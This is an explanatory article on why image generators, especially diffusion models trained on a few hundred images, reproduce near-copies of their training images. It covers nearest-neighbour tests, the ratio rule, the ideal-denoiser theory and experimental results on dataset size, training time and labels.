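# Memorisation by image generators trained on very small datasets, and how nearest-neighbour tests reveal it

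## What does it mean for an image generator to copy its training images?

An image generator is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces pictures after being trained on existing ones. Those existing pictures are its training images, and together they form its training set. Researchers usually keep some pictures from the same source out of training. These held-out images are used for comparison because the generator had no chance to copy them.

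A good generator produces new pictures that could have come from the same source as its training images. A generator trained on only a few hundred images can instead produce a near-copy, which is a particular training image with only some noise, blur, a change of brightness or a slight shift. Memorisation is a generator's tendency to output near-copies. It matters most when the training images are private. Some researchers have proposed protecting patients by sharing generated medical images in place of real ones, but this fails if a generated scan is a near-copy of a patient's scan. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, usually cited under co-author Nicholas Carlini's name) tests whether generated images can provide this protection.

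Most of the research concerns two families of generator. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and has to tell which are real. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Robb, Chu and colleagues, 2020) formally describes training as adjusting the generator to maximise the discriminator's error. The generator never receives the training images itself and learns about them only through the discriminator.

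A diffusion model is a noise remover. During training, the procedure takes a training image x, mixes it with random noise ε to get

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

and asks the network to predict ε. The number a runs from 1 (the clean image) down to 0 (pure noise), so the network practises at every level of noise. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, removing a little noise each time, until an image remains. A latent diffusion model does the same thing to a compressed version of the image: one network shrinks each picture to a smaller array of numbers, the diffusion runs on those, and a decoder expands the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model that features in much of this research, works this way.

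### Distances, nearest neighbours and the ratio rule

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs for training, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Any two lists of the same length have a distance between them. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Nasr and colleagues use

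d(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n ),

where n is the length of the lists. If every value in one image differs by 0.05 from its counterpart in the other, the distance is 0.05. For a sense of scale, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it by about 0.02.

An output's nearest neighbour is the training image closest to it under a chosen measure of distance. Every output has one, even a completely original picture, so evidence of copying depends on how close the neighbour is. Pixel distance is a rather crude way to judge this, because shifting a training image sideways by a few pixels can make its distance to the original large, although anybody would call it the same picture. Researchers therefore also use measures such as structural similarity (SSIM), or compare embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar images get similar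 lists.

On CIFAR-10, the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image is not enough to show whether it is a copy. When Nasr and colleagues flagged every output below a strict cut-off of 0.05, nearly all the flagged images were plain blue skies and green landscapes. One of their examples, which was not a copy, was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images, all with blue sky, were equally close. Another, which was a copy, was slightly further from its nearest training image, at 0.07, but more than 0.2 from almost every other.

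Hence the ratio rule, which compares the nearest training image with the runner-up. Write d₁ for the distance from an output to its nearest training image and d₂ for the distance to the second nearest. The output counts as a copy if

d₁ < d₂ / 3.

Under this rule, an output with d₁ = 0.05 is a copy if d₂ = 0.20 but not if d₂ = 0.055. The rule comes from *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Gu, Du and colleagues adopted it in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) on the grounds that the threshold of one third, though chosen empirically, agrees with human judgements of which images are copies.

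The rule is still used, for example in *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026), which applies it to a model that builds images by filling in masked pieces. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a looser cut-off, flagging an output if its nearest neighbour is at least 1.5 times closer than the second nearest, rather than three times. Percentages of "memorised" images are comparable only if they use the same cut-off. The rule is also unreliable when the training set contains the same photograph twice, because a perfect copy of it has d₁ and d₂ both near zero, and their ratio is then uninformative.

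### Overfitting without copying

Overfitting and memorisation are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A generator overfits when, on average, it fits its training images better than held-out ones. This can happen without any of its outputs being a near-copy of a training image.

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) uses embeddings to measure how similar each output is to its nearest training image, and does the same for held-out photographs as a baseline. The outputs averaged 0.850 and the held-out photographs 0.890, so the outputs were, on average, less similar to the training set than real photographs the model hadn't trained on. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against occasional copying, because a handful of near-copies would barely change the average.

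Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, studied the opposite case, where outputs do fall closer to the training images. They pooled training images with an equal number of held-out ones and recorded which group each output's nearest neighbour belonged to. If a generator's outputs are no closer to its training images than to the held-out ones, the split should be roughly even. For seven of 24 generators whose outputs contained essentially no copies, the nearest neighbour was a training image more often than chance would explain. None of the 24 stood out when they counted only matches close enough to be near-copies, so the seven had overfitted without copying.

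A network can also respond differently to its training images even when its outputs almost never copy them. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a diffusion model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and found just four copies among 50,000 outputs. They then passed images through the network repeatedly, feeding each result back in at a fixed noise setting, and recorded the highest setting at which each image remained stable. When they compared a random training image with a random held-out image, this score identified the training image about 90% of the time.

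Conversely, a model can memorise images without showing much sign of overfitting. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) studied variational autoencoders, generators that learn to compress images and rebuild them. They measured memorisation by how much more probable an image becomes under the model when it is included in the training set. With a low learning rate, the usual sign of overfitting, a gap between performance on training and held-out images, disappeared, but some images still had high memorisation scores. One image was a far outlier when left out of the training set but about as probable as a typical example of its kind when included. The score measures how much the model depends on an image, not whether it generates copies of it, but the result shows that a healthy training curve does not rule out memorisation of a particular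 image.

For a model taken as a whole, the evidence fits van den Burg and Williams's view, that a generator can memorise in one region of the space of images and generalise in another, better than Yoon and colleagues' view that memorising and generalising exclude each other. López Amado and colleagues trained a model on all of CIFAR-10, with 64 of the images repeated between 2 and 800 times each. About a third of its outputs were copies of those 64, and the rest were new pictures of nearly normal quality. Yoon and colleagues contrast generators with image classifiers, which can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Their view is more convincing when a generator has stored practically everything or practically nothing.

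### Two ways to count copies

We can measure how much a generator copies in two ways. The copied share of outputs is the fraction of generated images that are near-copies of training images. The copied share of training images is the fraction of training images that have a near-copy among the outputs.

Suppose a generator has 100 training images and produces 10 outputs, of which 8 are copies of the same 2 training images. Then 80% of the outputs are copies, but only 2% of the training images have been copied. The outputs would be of little use to somebody who wants new data.

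In real models, the share of outputs that are copies can differ widely from the share of training images that are copied. In the experiment with 64 repeated images, 16,605 of 50,000 outputs (33%) were copies, but they can account for at most 64 of the 50,000 distinct training images (0.13%). The two shares are closer when the training set is small and has no repeats. Majhi and Bagchi trained a diffusion model on 200 images, and 401 of its 500 outputs (80%) were copies, covering 128 of the training images (64%).

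The share of training images that are copied can only rise as one generates more images, since each new output is another chance for a training image not yet copied to appear. This share therefore means little without the number of outputs. Generating more images doesn't push the share of outputs that are copies up in the same way, but only makes the estimate more precise. Some studies, such as *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which draws 4,000 outputs per model, compute statistics both per output and per training image.

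### Why the usual quality score misses copying

Researchers mostly grade image generators by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, where lower is better. To compute it, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through a network that turns each picture into a list of features. One then summarises each set by the average of its features (μ) and their covariance (C), which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The score is

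FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Cᵣ + C_g − 2√(Cᵣ C_g) ),

with r for real and g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If a generator returns its training set verbatim, its outputs have exactly the same averages and covariances as that set. Both terms of the FID formula are then zero, which gives the best possible score. The formula does not check whether individual outputs match individual training images. In practice, Gu and colleagues found FID close to its best possible value for models that memorised a large share of their training data.

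Robb and colleagues showed that when training images are few, FID can improve as a generator memorises them, even if the score is computed against a much larger set of real images. They took a GAN that already produced English characters and continued its training on 10 characters of the Kannada script, scoring it against the 2,000 Kannada characters from which the 10 came. The FID improved from 154 early in training to 93 at the end, while the outputs turned into the 10 training characters. Choosing the training step with the best FID would therefore have meant choosing an overfitted model. This happens because ten images drawn at random from a large set have, apart from sampling error, the same average and spread as the whole set, and a generator that memorises them reproduces those statistics.

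FID reacts to some copying. It rose to 26.46 in the model with 64 repeated images, against 3.90 for a comparable model without the repeats, and fell to 4.70 when the copies were left out. The score rose because the outputs lacked variety. A third of them showed the same few pictures, which moved the overall statistics away from those of CIFAR-10. If the generator had copied evenly from the whole training set, its score would have looked excellent.

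### From chance sightings to systematic searches

Some early evidence of copying was found by chance, since the standard score was no help. While working on CIFAR-10, van den Burg and Williams noticed that certain photographs of cars appear several times in the training set with slight variations. They then recognised the same cars in the sample figures of two recent papers on generative models, one of which showed one of the cars twice. They did not know whether there were other copies, and they pointed out that a small display of outputs with no match in the training set proves very little about the rest of the outputs.

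In 2022, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues searched systematically for replication in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. They counted an output as a replica if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that appeared identically in a training image, ignoring small changes in appearance. They tested how well ten networks found such matches and searched with the best ones. Diffusion models they trained on 300 and 3,000 celebrity photographs both produced blatant copies, though the model trained on 3,000 did so infrequently. A model trained on the full set produced lookalikes but no exact copies.

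Somepalli et al. generated pictures with Stable Diffusion from 9,000 captions in its training data. About 170 of the outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score to a training image above the level at which the researchers saw a significant amount of copying. The true rate is probably higher, because they could search only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data.

Nasr and colleagues wanted something stricter. Under their definition, a training image x is extractable if some efficient procedure, without having x as an input, can get the model to produce an image x̂ with

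d(x, x̂) ≤ δ

for a chosen small distance δ. This is narrow on purpose. Asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced an entirely recognisable one, and it did not count, because its nearest training images were all at distances above 0.3.

To find copies that did count, they took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. They suspected memorisation when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, because different random noise normally gives different pictures. They then compared the suspected copies with the training images and confirmed 94 at δ = 0.15. Checking by eye brought the total to 109.

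That is far smaller than the 1.88% reported by Somepalli and colleagues, but the two figures do not contradict each other. The smaller figure is based on distinct training images that the generator reproduced almost whole, while the 1.88% is based on outputs strongly similar to any part of a training image.

For CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the images, and generated about a million pictures. They abandoned the fixed cut-off because of the blue skies, and found that neither SSIM nor embedding distance was a reliable replacement. Instead, they used a variant of the ratio rule, dividing the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. This test found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

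Even this measure can produce false matches. When *SolidMark* (2025) applied it to 5,000 outputs of another CIFAR-10 model, the supposed strongest copies were mostly pictures of a single colour. The remedy was to cut both images into patches and score them by the largest distance between patches, so that two images could no longer match on a plain background alone.

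## Why does a diffusion model trained on few images reproduce them?

A diffusion model reproduces its training images because doing so is the best possible solution to its training task. Most models produce new images because they fall short of this solution, and why they fall short is harder to explain. When there are only a few hundred training images, little prevents a model from reaching it.

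### The training task and its perfect solution

As before, training adds random noise ε to a training image x. The derivation is simpler if the image keeps its full strength and only the noise level σ varies:

y = x + σ · ε.

Each value in ε comes from a bell curve of width 1. The network receives y and σ and returns an image D(y). The penalty is the squared error

‖D(y) − x‖²,

where ‖a − b‖ is the pixel distance from the previous section without the division by n. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. It makes no real difference whether the network predicts the clean image or the noise, since subtracting one from y gives the other.

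Now suppose there are N training images, x₁ to x_N, all used equally often. A noisy picture y could have started as any of them, but those close to y are likelier origins than those far away. From the formula for the bell curve, the probability that y came from xᵢ is

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

If the network returns D for this y, its average penalty is Σ wᵢ ‖D − xᵢ‖². To find the lowest value, set the derivative to zero, which gives 2 Σ wᵢ (D − xᵢ) = 0. The weights add up to 1, so the best answer is

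D*(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ,

a weighted average of the training images. This is the ideal denoiser. Gu and colleagues also show that the training loss equals a constant plus the network's average squared distance from this ideal, measured on noisy training images. Lowering the loss and approaching D* are therefore the same thing.

The weight on each training image depends on the noise level σ. Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images with values 0 and 10, and the noisy value is 4. The squared distances are 16 and 36, so the weight on 10 is exp(−10/σ²) times the weight on 0.

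| Noise level σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 10 | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.248 | 2.48 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

Suppose the training set has two points, 0 and 10, and the denoiser receives the noisy value 4. At σ = 10, the noise is as large as the gap between the points, so 4 could easily have come from either, and the ideal denoiser returns a blend of the two. At σ = 1, 4 is far more likely to have come from 0, so the ideal denoiser returns that training point almost exactly.

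### Why sampling ends on a training image

During generation, the noise level σ falls in steps, and each step moves the picture part of the way towards the denoiser's current output. A step that halves σ moves the picture half of the way.

If the example starts at 4 with σ = 10 and σ halves at each step, the value rises to 4.38, stays at about 4.38, and then drops to 3.54, 1.77 and 0.88. The last step, to σ = 0, brings it to 0. The value drifts slightly towards the middle while the noise is high, then moves directly to one point once the noise is low enough for that point to receive most of the weight.

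López Amado and colleagues prove that repeated denoising with the ideal denoiser can settle at either of two equally common training points, a distance d apart, only when the noise level σ is below d/2, which is 5 in the example. Above that level, repeated denoising moves every value to the midpoint.

The same thing happens with real images, in thousands of dimensions. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe it as positive feedback. When the picture is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, that image gets more weight. The extra weight pulls the picture closer, which raises the weight again. Gu and colleagues prove that the process ends at the nearest training image as the final noise level goes to zero.

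A diffusion model that minimises its training loss perfectly returns only its training images, however many there are. Kamb and Ganguli point out that any originality must therefore come from a failure to learn the ideal denoiser. This could happen because the network is too small, its design favours other solutions, or training stops too early.

### Is the network too small?

The ideal denoiser has to contain every training image and, at low noise, switch abruptly from one to another. A network with too few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can't represent such a function.

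Gu and colleagues measured this limit as the largest training set for which at least 90% of a model's outputs are copies. They used a U-Net, the standard network for diffusion, which shrinks the picture in stages and then expands it again. The limit for their basic version was about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Making its layers two and a half times as wide raised the limit to about 5,000. Adding depth had much less effect. The limit rose at first and then fell, and for a very deep model with 138 million parameters it was only between 1,000 and 2,000 images.

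A model seems to need far more capacity to reproduce pictures than to label them. Gu and colleagues note that an image classifier with fewer than 25 million parameters can almost memorise the 1.28 million labelled pictures in ImageNet. A diffusion model with about 56 million parameters copied none of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, probably because a generator has to store the pictures themselves, while a classifier only has to store one label for each.

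Still, capacity can't be the whole explanation, because larger models would then be closer to the ideal denoiser everywhere. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared pretrained models of four sizes and found that larger ones were closer to the ideal in the regions where noisy training images fall, but further from it elsewhere. The models had enough capacity to fit the ideal and did so where training gave them examples, but their behaviour outside those regions depended on something other than capacity.

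### Does the network's design favour new pictures?

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then started both networks in each pair from the same noise. When the sets were small, each network returned faces from its own set. With 100,000 faces per set, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled neither training set.

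This is hard to explain if each network was approximating its own ideal denoiser, because those two denoisers would produce different images. Both networks had evidently learned what faces in general look like. Even 100,000 examples are far too few to determine that on their own in thousands of dimensions, so the network's design and the way it learns must also shape the result.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how a trained network removes noise from a given picture. It behaves as if it splits the picture into a set of patterns, keeps those that are strong compared with the noise, and shrinks the others. The patterns are waves that follow the outlines of objects and ripple across smooth areas. To check that the preference for these waves came from the network, they trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. The waves still appeared, and made the denoising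 slightly worse than it could have been.

This preference may be limited to convolutional U-Nets. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for it in those networks but not in a transformer, the other common design. Transformers also generate new pictures, so a preference for wave patterns can't be the general explanation for how models do this.

Kamb and Ganguli proposed two simpler preferences, both of which come from convolution. A convolutional network computes each output pixel by applying a small filter to the surrounding pixels, and it uses the same filter everywhere. Two restrictions follow:

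- **Locality:** each output pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy picture around it.
- **Equivariance:** shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network doesn't use a pixel's position in the picture.

They then derived the best possible denoiser under these restrictions. Its formula has the same form, but the weighted average is now over patches of training images, with separate weights for each pixel. The sky in one corner can converge to a patch from one photograph while the grass below converges to a patch from another. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally, and a huge number of such mosaics are possible. A model with equivariance but no locality could produce only shifted copies of its training images.

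A simple example has two training images, one all black and one all white. An unrestricted ideal denoiser can generate only those two images. If the denoiser sees only the 3 × 3 patch around each pixel, it can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

This theory is persuasive because it predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. On four standard datasets, the formula accounted for a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in the output of the best-matched network. It also reproduced familiar mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are only a few pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

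The fit is weaker for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. For one such model on CIFAR-10, the median fit was about 77%. The unrestricted ideal denoiser reached only 48% on the same pictures, so the theory still explains a good deal. But it is incomplete for most modern generators, which use attention.

Small design choices also affect how much a model copies. Gu and colleagues trained two versions of the U-Net, DDPM++ and NCSN++, on the same small dataset. More than 90% of one version's outputs were copies, compared with about 45% of the other's. Both are convolutional networks, so the general properties of locality and equivariance can't explain the difference.

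### Does training stop too early to copy?

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, studied when copying begins. They trained U-Nets with about 4 million parameters on sets of small greyscale faces, the smallest containing 128 images. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and counted the copies with the ratio rule.

Two times stood out. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image:

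- time to good pictures ≈ 100,000 steps
- time to copying ≈ 300 × N steps

With 1,000 images, copying begins at around step 300,000, and the model makes good new pictures for a long stretch before that. With 32,768 images, copying would begin at nearly 10 million steps. If training stops before copying begins, the model doesn't copy, even if it would have done so eventually.

The model overfits before it reproduces training images. The losses on training and held-out images were nearly identical early on, then separated, and copies appeared in the outputs only some time after that. The time before the losses separated grew in proportion to the number of training images.

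Copying takes longer to begin with a larger training set, even when each image has been used equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the entire training set at every step, and the time to copying still grew in proportion to N. The delay therefore can't be explained by each image coming up less often in a larger set.

One explanation is that the ideal denoiser has a smooth part, which captures what the images have in common and hardly depends on which examples are in the training set, and a jagged part, which switches sharply between individual training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and adding images makes the jagged part more irregular and slower to learn. A mathematical analysis of a simplified network in which only the last layer learns supports this explanation. The network's learning speeds fall into two groups. Speeds in the first group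 don't depend on the number of training examples, while speeds in the second fall in inverse proportion to it.

If the training set is large enough, a given network never copies, however long it trains, because it lacks the capacity to represent the jagged part. With fewer images, it avoids copying only if training stops early enough.

### What changes with a few hundred images

Training on only a few hundred images removes both kinds of protection, including the one that comes from limited capacity. 300 greyscale faces at 32 × 32 pixels contain about 307,000 pixel values, and even Bonnaire and colleagues' modest network had 4 million parameters. By comparison, 32,768 such faces contain about 34 million values. Parameters don't store pixels one for one, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an ordinary network easily has enough capacity to memorise a few hundred images.

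The preference for local patches also gets weaker. A mosaic can form only if several training images have patches that could plausibly fit in the same place. If there are few images and the patches are fairly large, a patch of the noisy picture may resemble only one of them. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they tend to match the same image, and the mosaic becomes a copy. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that build images from a fixed set of values rather than continuous ones. In those models, the protection from locality and equivariance decays when the dataset is small and the patches are large, and it disappears when a patch covers the whole picture.

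Locality doesn't strictly limit a U-Net because, as Kamb and Ganguli note, the patch it can use extends over the entire picture. On the face photographs, their U-Net learned to use each pixel's position, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph. Anatomy also appears in similar places in medical scans taken in a standard position. A U-Net starts with a tendency towards local solutions, but enough training on a small set can override it.

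Finally, there's time. The two times in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments are equal when

300 × N = 100,000,

which gives N ≈ 330. With more images than that, there is a period when the pictures are good and not yet copied. With fewer, copying begins before quality has levelled off. For 200 images it would begin at around step 60,000, so there would be no good moment to stop.

I wouldn't treat 330 as a constant of nature.

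Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long a model trains before it makes good pictures, and how long before it copies its training images. They used small greyscale faces and a basic optimiser. With Adam, the optimiser most people use, both times were far shorter in tests on synthetic data, and the number of training images at which the two times coincide could change. Using a smaller network may not help much, though. When they varied the network's width, from 1 million to 16 million parameters, wider networks reached both good pictures and copying sooner, by the same factor, so the two times still coincided at roughly the same number of images. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found a compatible pattern on synthetic data. Its models produced valid new examples before they began copying, and the gap between the two shrank as the models grew, up to a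 certain capacity.

### Which noise levels cause the copying?

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that trained diffusion models don't do their copying at low noise. This differs from the ideal denoiser, which comes closest to copying at low noise, where it returns the nearest training image.

One experiment compared two diffusion models of the same design, one trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other on all 50,000. By the ratio rule, 92.2% of the first model's outputs were copies, and none of the second model's were. The researchers then generated images with one model, switching to the other for part of the noise range, and counted the copies among 256 outputs.

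| Noise levels where the other model takes over | Copies, starting from the 1,000-image model | Copies, starting from the 50,000-image model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

Replacing the model in the middle range completely reverses the result, while replacing it at either end has almost no effect. The evidence is unusually clear, but it comes from one pair of models, and the middle range is wide, with its highest value about 60 times its lowest.

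At high noise, the ideal denoiser returns a blend of many images, so a network can match it perfectly without learning any one of them. Dodson and colleagues prove that at very high noise the ideal denoiser depends almost entirely on the average of the images and how their pixels vary together.

At low noise, the training data almost never determine how the network denoises a new picture. Random noise in a picture with many pixels has a very predictable total size. A noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 55σ from the original, because 55 is roughly the square root of the image's 3,072 values. The noisy versions of one image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. When σ is below about 0.2, the shells of different training images don't overlap, and a noisy version of a new picture almost never falls inside any of them. Training determines the network's output only inside the shells.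 Infinitely many denoisers fit the training data equally well but differ outside the shells, so the network's built-in biases decide its output there.

In the middle range of noise levels, both conditions for copying hold. The shells are large enough to cover most places where a noisy new picture could be, so the network has learned the ideal denoiser there, and that denoiser puts nearly all its weight on one training image. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the largest weight averages about 0.95 at σ = 2.25.

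Dodson and colleagues also tested single steps by adding noise to held-out images and denoising them once. The model trained on 1,000 images turned at most about 26% of them into copies, with the peak at σ between 1.1 and 5.3, and almost none at very low noise. The ideal denoiser turned nearly all of them into copies once σ was below 0.3. So a model can copy 92% of the time and still be far from the ideal denoiser at most noise levels. Generation takes many steps, and the positive feedback described by Kamb and Ganguli probably turns a modest tendency to copy at middle noise levels into a near-certain copy. The low-noise steps then only remove the remaining noise from a picture that is already close to a training image.

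### How training settings shift the onset

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) tested the competing explanations on U-Nets trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They changed one setting at a time and defined the onset of memorisation as the point where the loss on held-out images separates from the loss on training images.

The training time before memorisation began grew in proportion to the number of training images, as Bonnaire and colleagues had found. Larger models, in a range from 3 million to 201 million parameters, began memorising sooner but made better pictures before then. Adding images also improves the pictures. Marion and Wu conclude that a simple ratio of model size to dataset size can't explain these results.

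Batch size is the number of images used in each training step. Doubling it halved the number of steps before copying began, at least between 16 and 128 images, so the onset of copying depended on the number of passes through the training set. Gu and colleagues found supporting evidence when they kept the number of passes fixed and raised the learning rate in line with the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 896 images then raised the share of copies only from 89.5% to 92.8%.

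This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. Each step was therefore one pass, yet larger sets still needed more passes before the model began copying. Perhaps the rule about passes holds only when batches are small compared with the training set, but neither paper settles this.

The learning rate controls how far each step changes the network. Raising it made memorisation start earlier, but by less than the larger steps alone would suggest. Theory predicts some resistance of this kind, because the ideal denoiser sits at a sharp minimum of the loss and training with large steps tends to bounce out of sharp minima. However, that theory concerns where training ends up, and Marion and Wu saw the effect while training was still under way.

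They consider it largely settled that big commercial-scale models mostly don't copy because their training sets are so large that training stops long before memorisation would begin. That seems right for images that appear only once in the training set. The same relationship between dataset size and memorisation means that a model trained on 300 scans starts copying almost at once.

### Random labels can trigger copying

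Many generators receive a label with each training image, such as "dog" or "ship", so that users can request a particular kind of picture. Gu and colleagues found that models trained with labels copied more than models trained without them. When they replaced the true labels with random ones, the models copied about as much as before, which suggests that the extra copying does not depend on the labels describing the images correctly.

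Copying depended on the number of different labels. When 5,000 CIFAR-10 images all had the same label, about 10% of outputs were copies, compared with over 90% when each image was randomly assigned one of 1,000 labels. Gu and colleagues then gave each of the 50,000 images in the full dataset its own label. More than 65% of outputs became copies, while the same model trained for equally long without labels produced none.

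The formula for the ideal denoiser explains much of this. When a model has labels, the ideal output for a given label is a weighted average over only the training images with that label. Labels therefore divide the training set into smaller ones. With 5,000 images and 1,000 labels, each average covers about five images. If every image has a unique label, the average has a single term with weight 1, so the ideal denoiser returns that image whatever the noise. The network then only has to learn which image belongs to which label, and no longer has to learn the sharp switches between neighbouring images, which are slow to learn.

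The result is also evidence against limited capacity as the main reason the unlabelled model didn't copy, since nearly the same network could reproduce a great many of the 50,000 images once each had a label. The comparison is imperfect because the part of the network that processes the labels adds parameters.

In a small labelled dataset, the number of images per label may matter more than the total. A collection of 5,000 scans labelled by patient, with only a few scans per patient, could behave like a much smaller one. A caption used for only one image should have the same effect as a unique label.

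## How few images are too few, and which ones are copied?

To measure how copying depends on the number of training images, Majhi and Bagchi trained the same small diffusion model on sets of 100 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, for 100,000 steps each time. They then generated 500 pictures with each trained model. An output counted as a near-copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the median distance between a real photograph and its nearest neighbour.

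| Training images | Near-copies among 500 outputs | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 200, second run | 394 | 130 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, second run | 6 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 training images, 97% of the outputs were near-copies. The share fell to 21% with 500 images and about 1% with 1,000. For this model and training length, a few hundred images were too few and 2,000 seemed enough.

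Finding no near-copies in 500 outputs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the copied share is below about 0.6%. For the two largest sets, Majhi and Bagchi compared the outputs with only 2,000 of the training images, which is 4% of the set of 50,000. For that set, if one output in ten had been a copy of a random training image, the search would still have missed every copy about 13% of the time. The much bigger model that Gu and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 copied none of its training images, which is better evidence for large sets.

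The models copied some training images more often than others. If each of the 401 copies in the first 200-image run had been equally likely to show any training image, they would have covered about 173 of the 200, but they covered 128. With 500 training images, the 103 copies would have covered about 93 images on the same assumption, but they covered 74.

### The threshold moves with training time and the model

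Majhi and Bagchi also trained a model on 1,000 images for 300,000 steps instead of 100,000. It produced 24 near-copies of 21 training images, compared with 2 and 6 in the shorter runs. So 1,000 images had seemed almost enough to prevent copying partly because training had stopped early.

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed copying over a much longer period. They trained models on sets of 128 to 4,096 colour ImageNet pictures, each 64 pixels wide. Training lasted 1 million steps, or 2 million for sets of 512 or more. At points during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted the copies with the ratio rule.

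| Training images | Last check before copying began | First check with lasting copying | Copied share of outputs later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | step 2,000 | step 3,000 | 99.8% at step 150,000 |
| 256 | step 3,000 | step 5,000 | 95.5% at step 200,000 |
| 512 | step 5,000 | step 7,000 | 85.0% at step 2,000,000 |
| 1,024 | step 15,000 | step 20,000 | 19.9% at step 2,000,000 |
| 2,048 | step 70,000 | step 100,000 | 0.57% at its peak |
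| 4,096 | none | none | 3 copies in 10,000 at step 500,000 |

The shares for 128 and 256 images come from the first check at which at least 95% of the outputs were copies. Those for 512 and 1,024 are the highest that the models reached. The table uses the more detailed figures that Sule and colleagues give with their sample pictures. These figures contradict their main text, which says that every model except the one trained on 4,096 images reached 100%.

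A model can start copying its training images long before most of its outputs are copies. With 128 training images, the first copies appeared by step 3,000 and made up 0.1% of the outputs. The share passed 95% only around step 150,000. A check of 500 outputs would miss a copied share of 0.1% about 60% of the time, so a model may have begun to copy even if a few hundred outputs contain no copies.

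The two experiments gave compatible results for datasets of about 2,000 images. After 100,000 steps, 2 in every 10,000 outputs from the 2,048-image model were copies. At that rate, 500 outputs would contain 0.1 copies on average, and Majhi and Bagchi found none in 500 outputs from their 2,000-image model.

Copying was not obvious from the loss on held-out pictures. In the ImageNet models, this loss kept falling throughout training, whatever the size of the training set, even when most outputs had become copies.

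How a model learns to remove noise also affects how much it copies. The models in the table learned to predict the noise in a picture. Sule and colleagues trained others by flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of a straight line from noise to a picture. With the same kind of network and 1,024 training images, the noise-predicting model never exceeded 19.9% copies, while the flow-matching model reached 96.2% by step 500,000.

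When models were trained on 10,240 pictures, the kind of picture made a large difference to how much they copied. By the end of training, about 23% of a noise-predicting model's outputs were copies when the pictures were small greyscale faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, compared with about 0% for ImageNet pictures. With flow matching, the shares were about 40% for CelebA and 0.1% for ImageNet.

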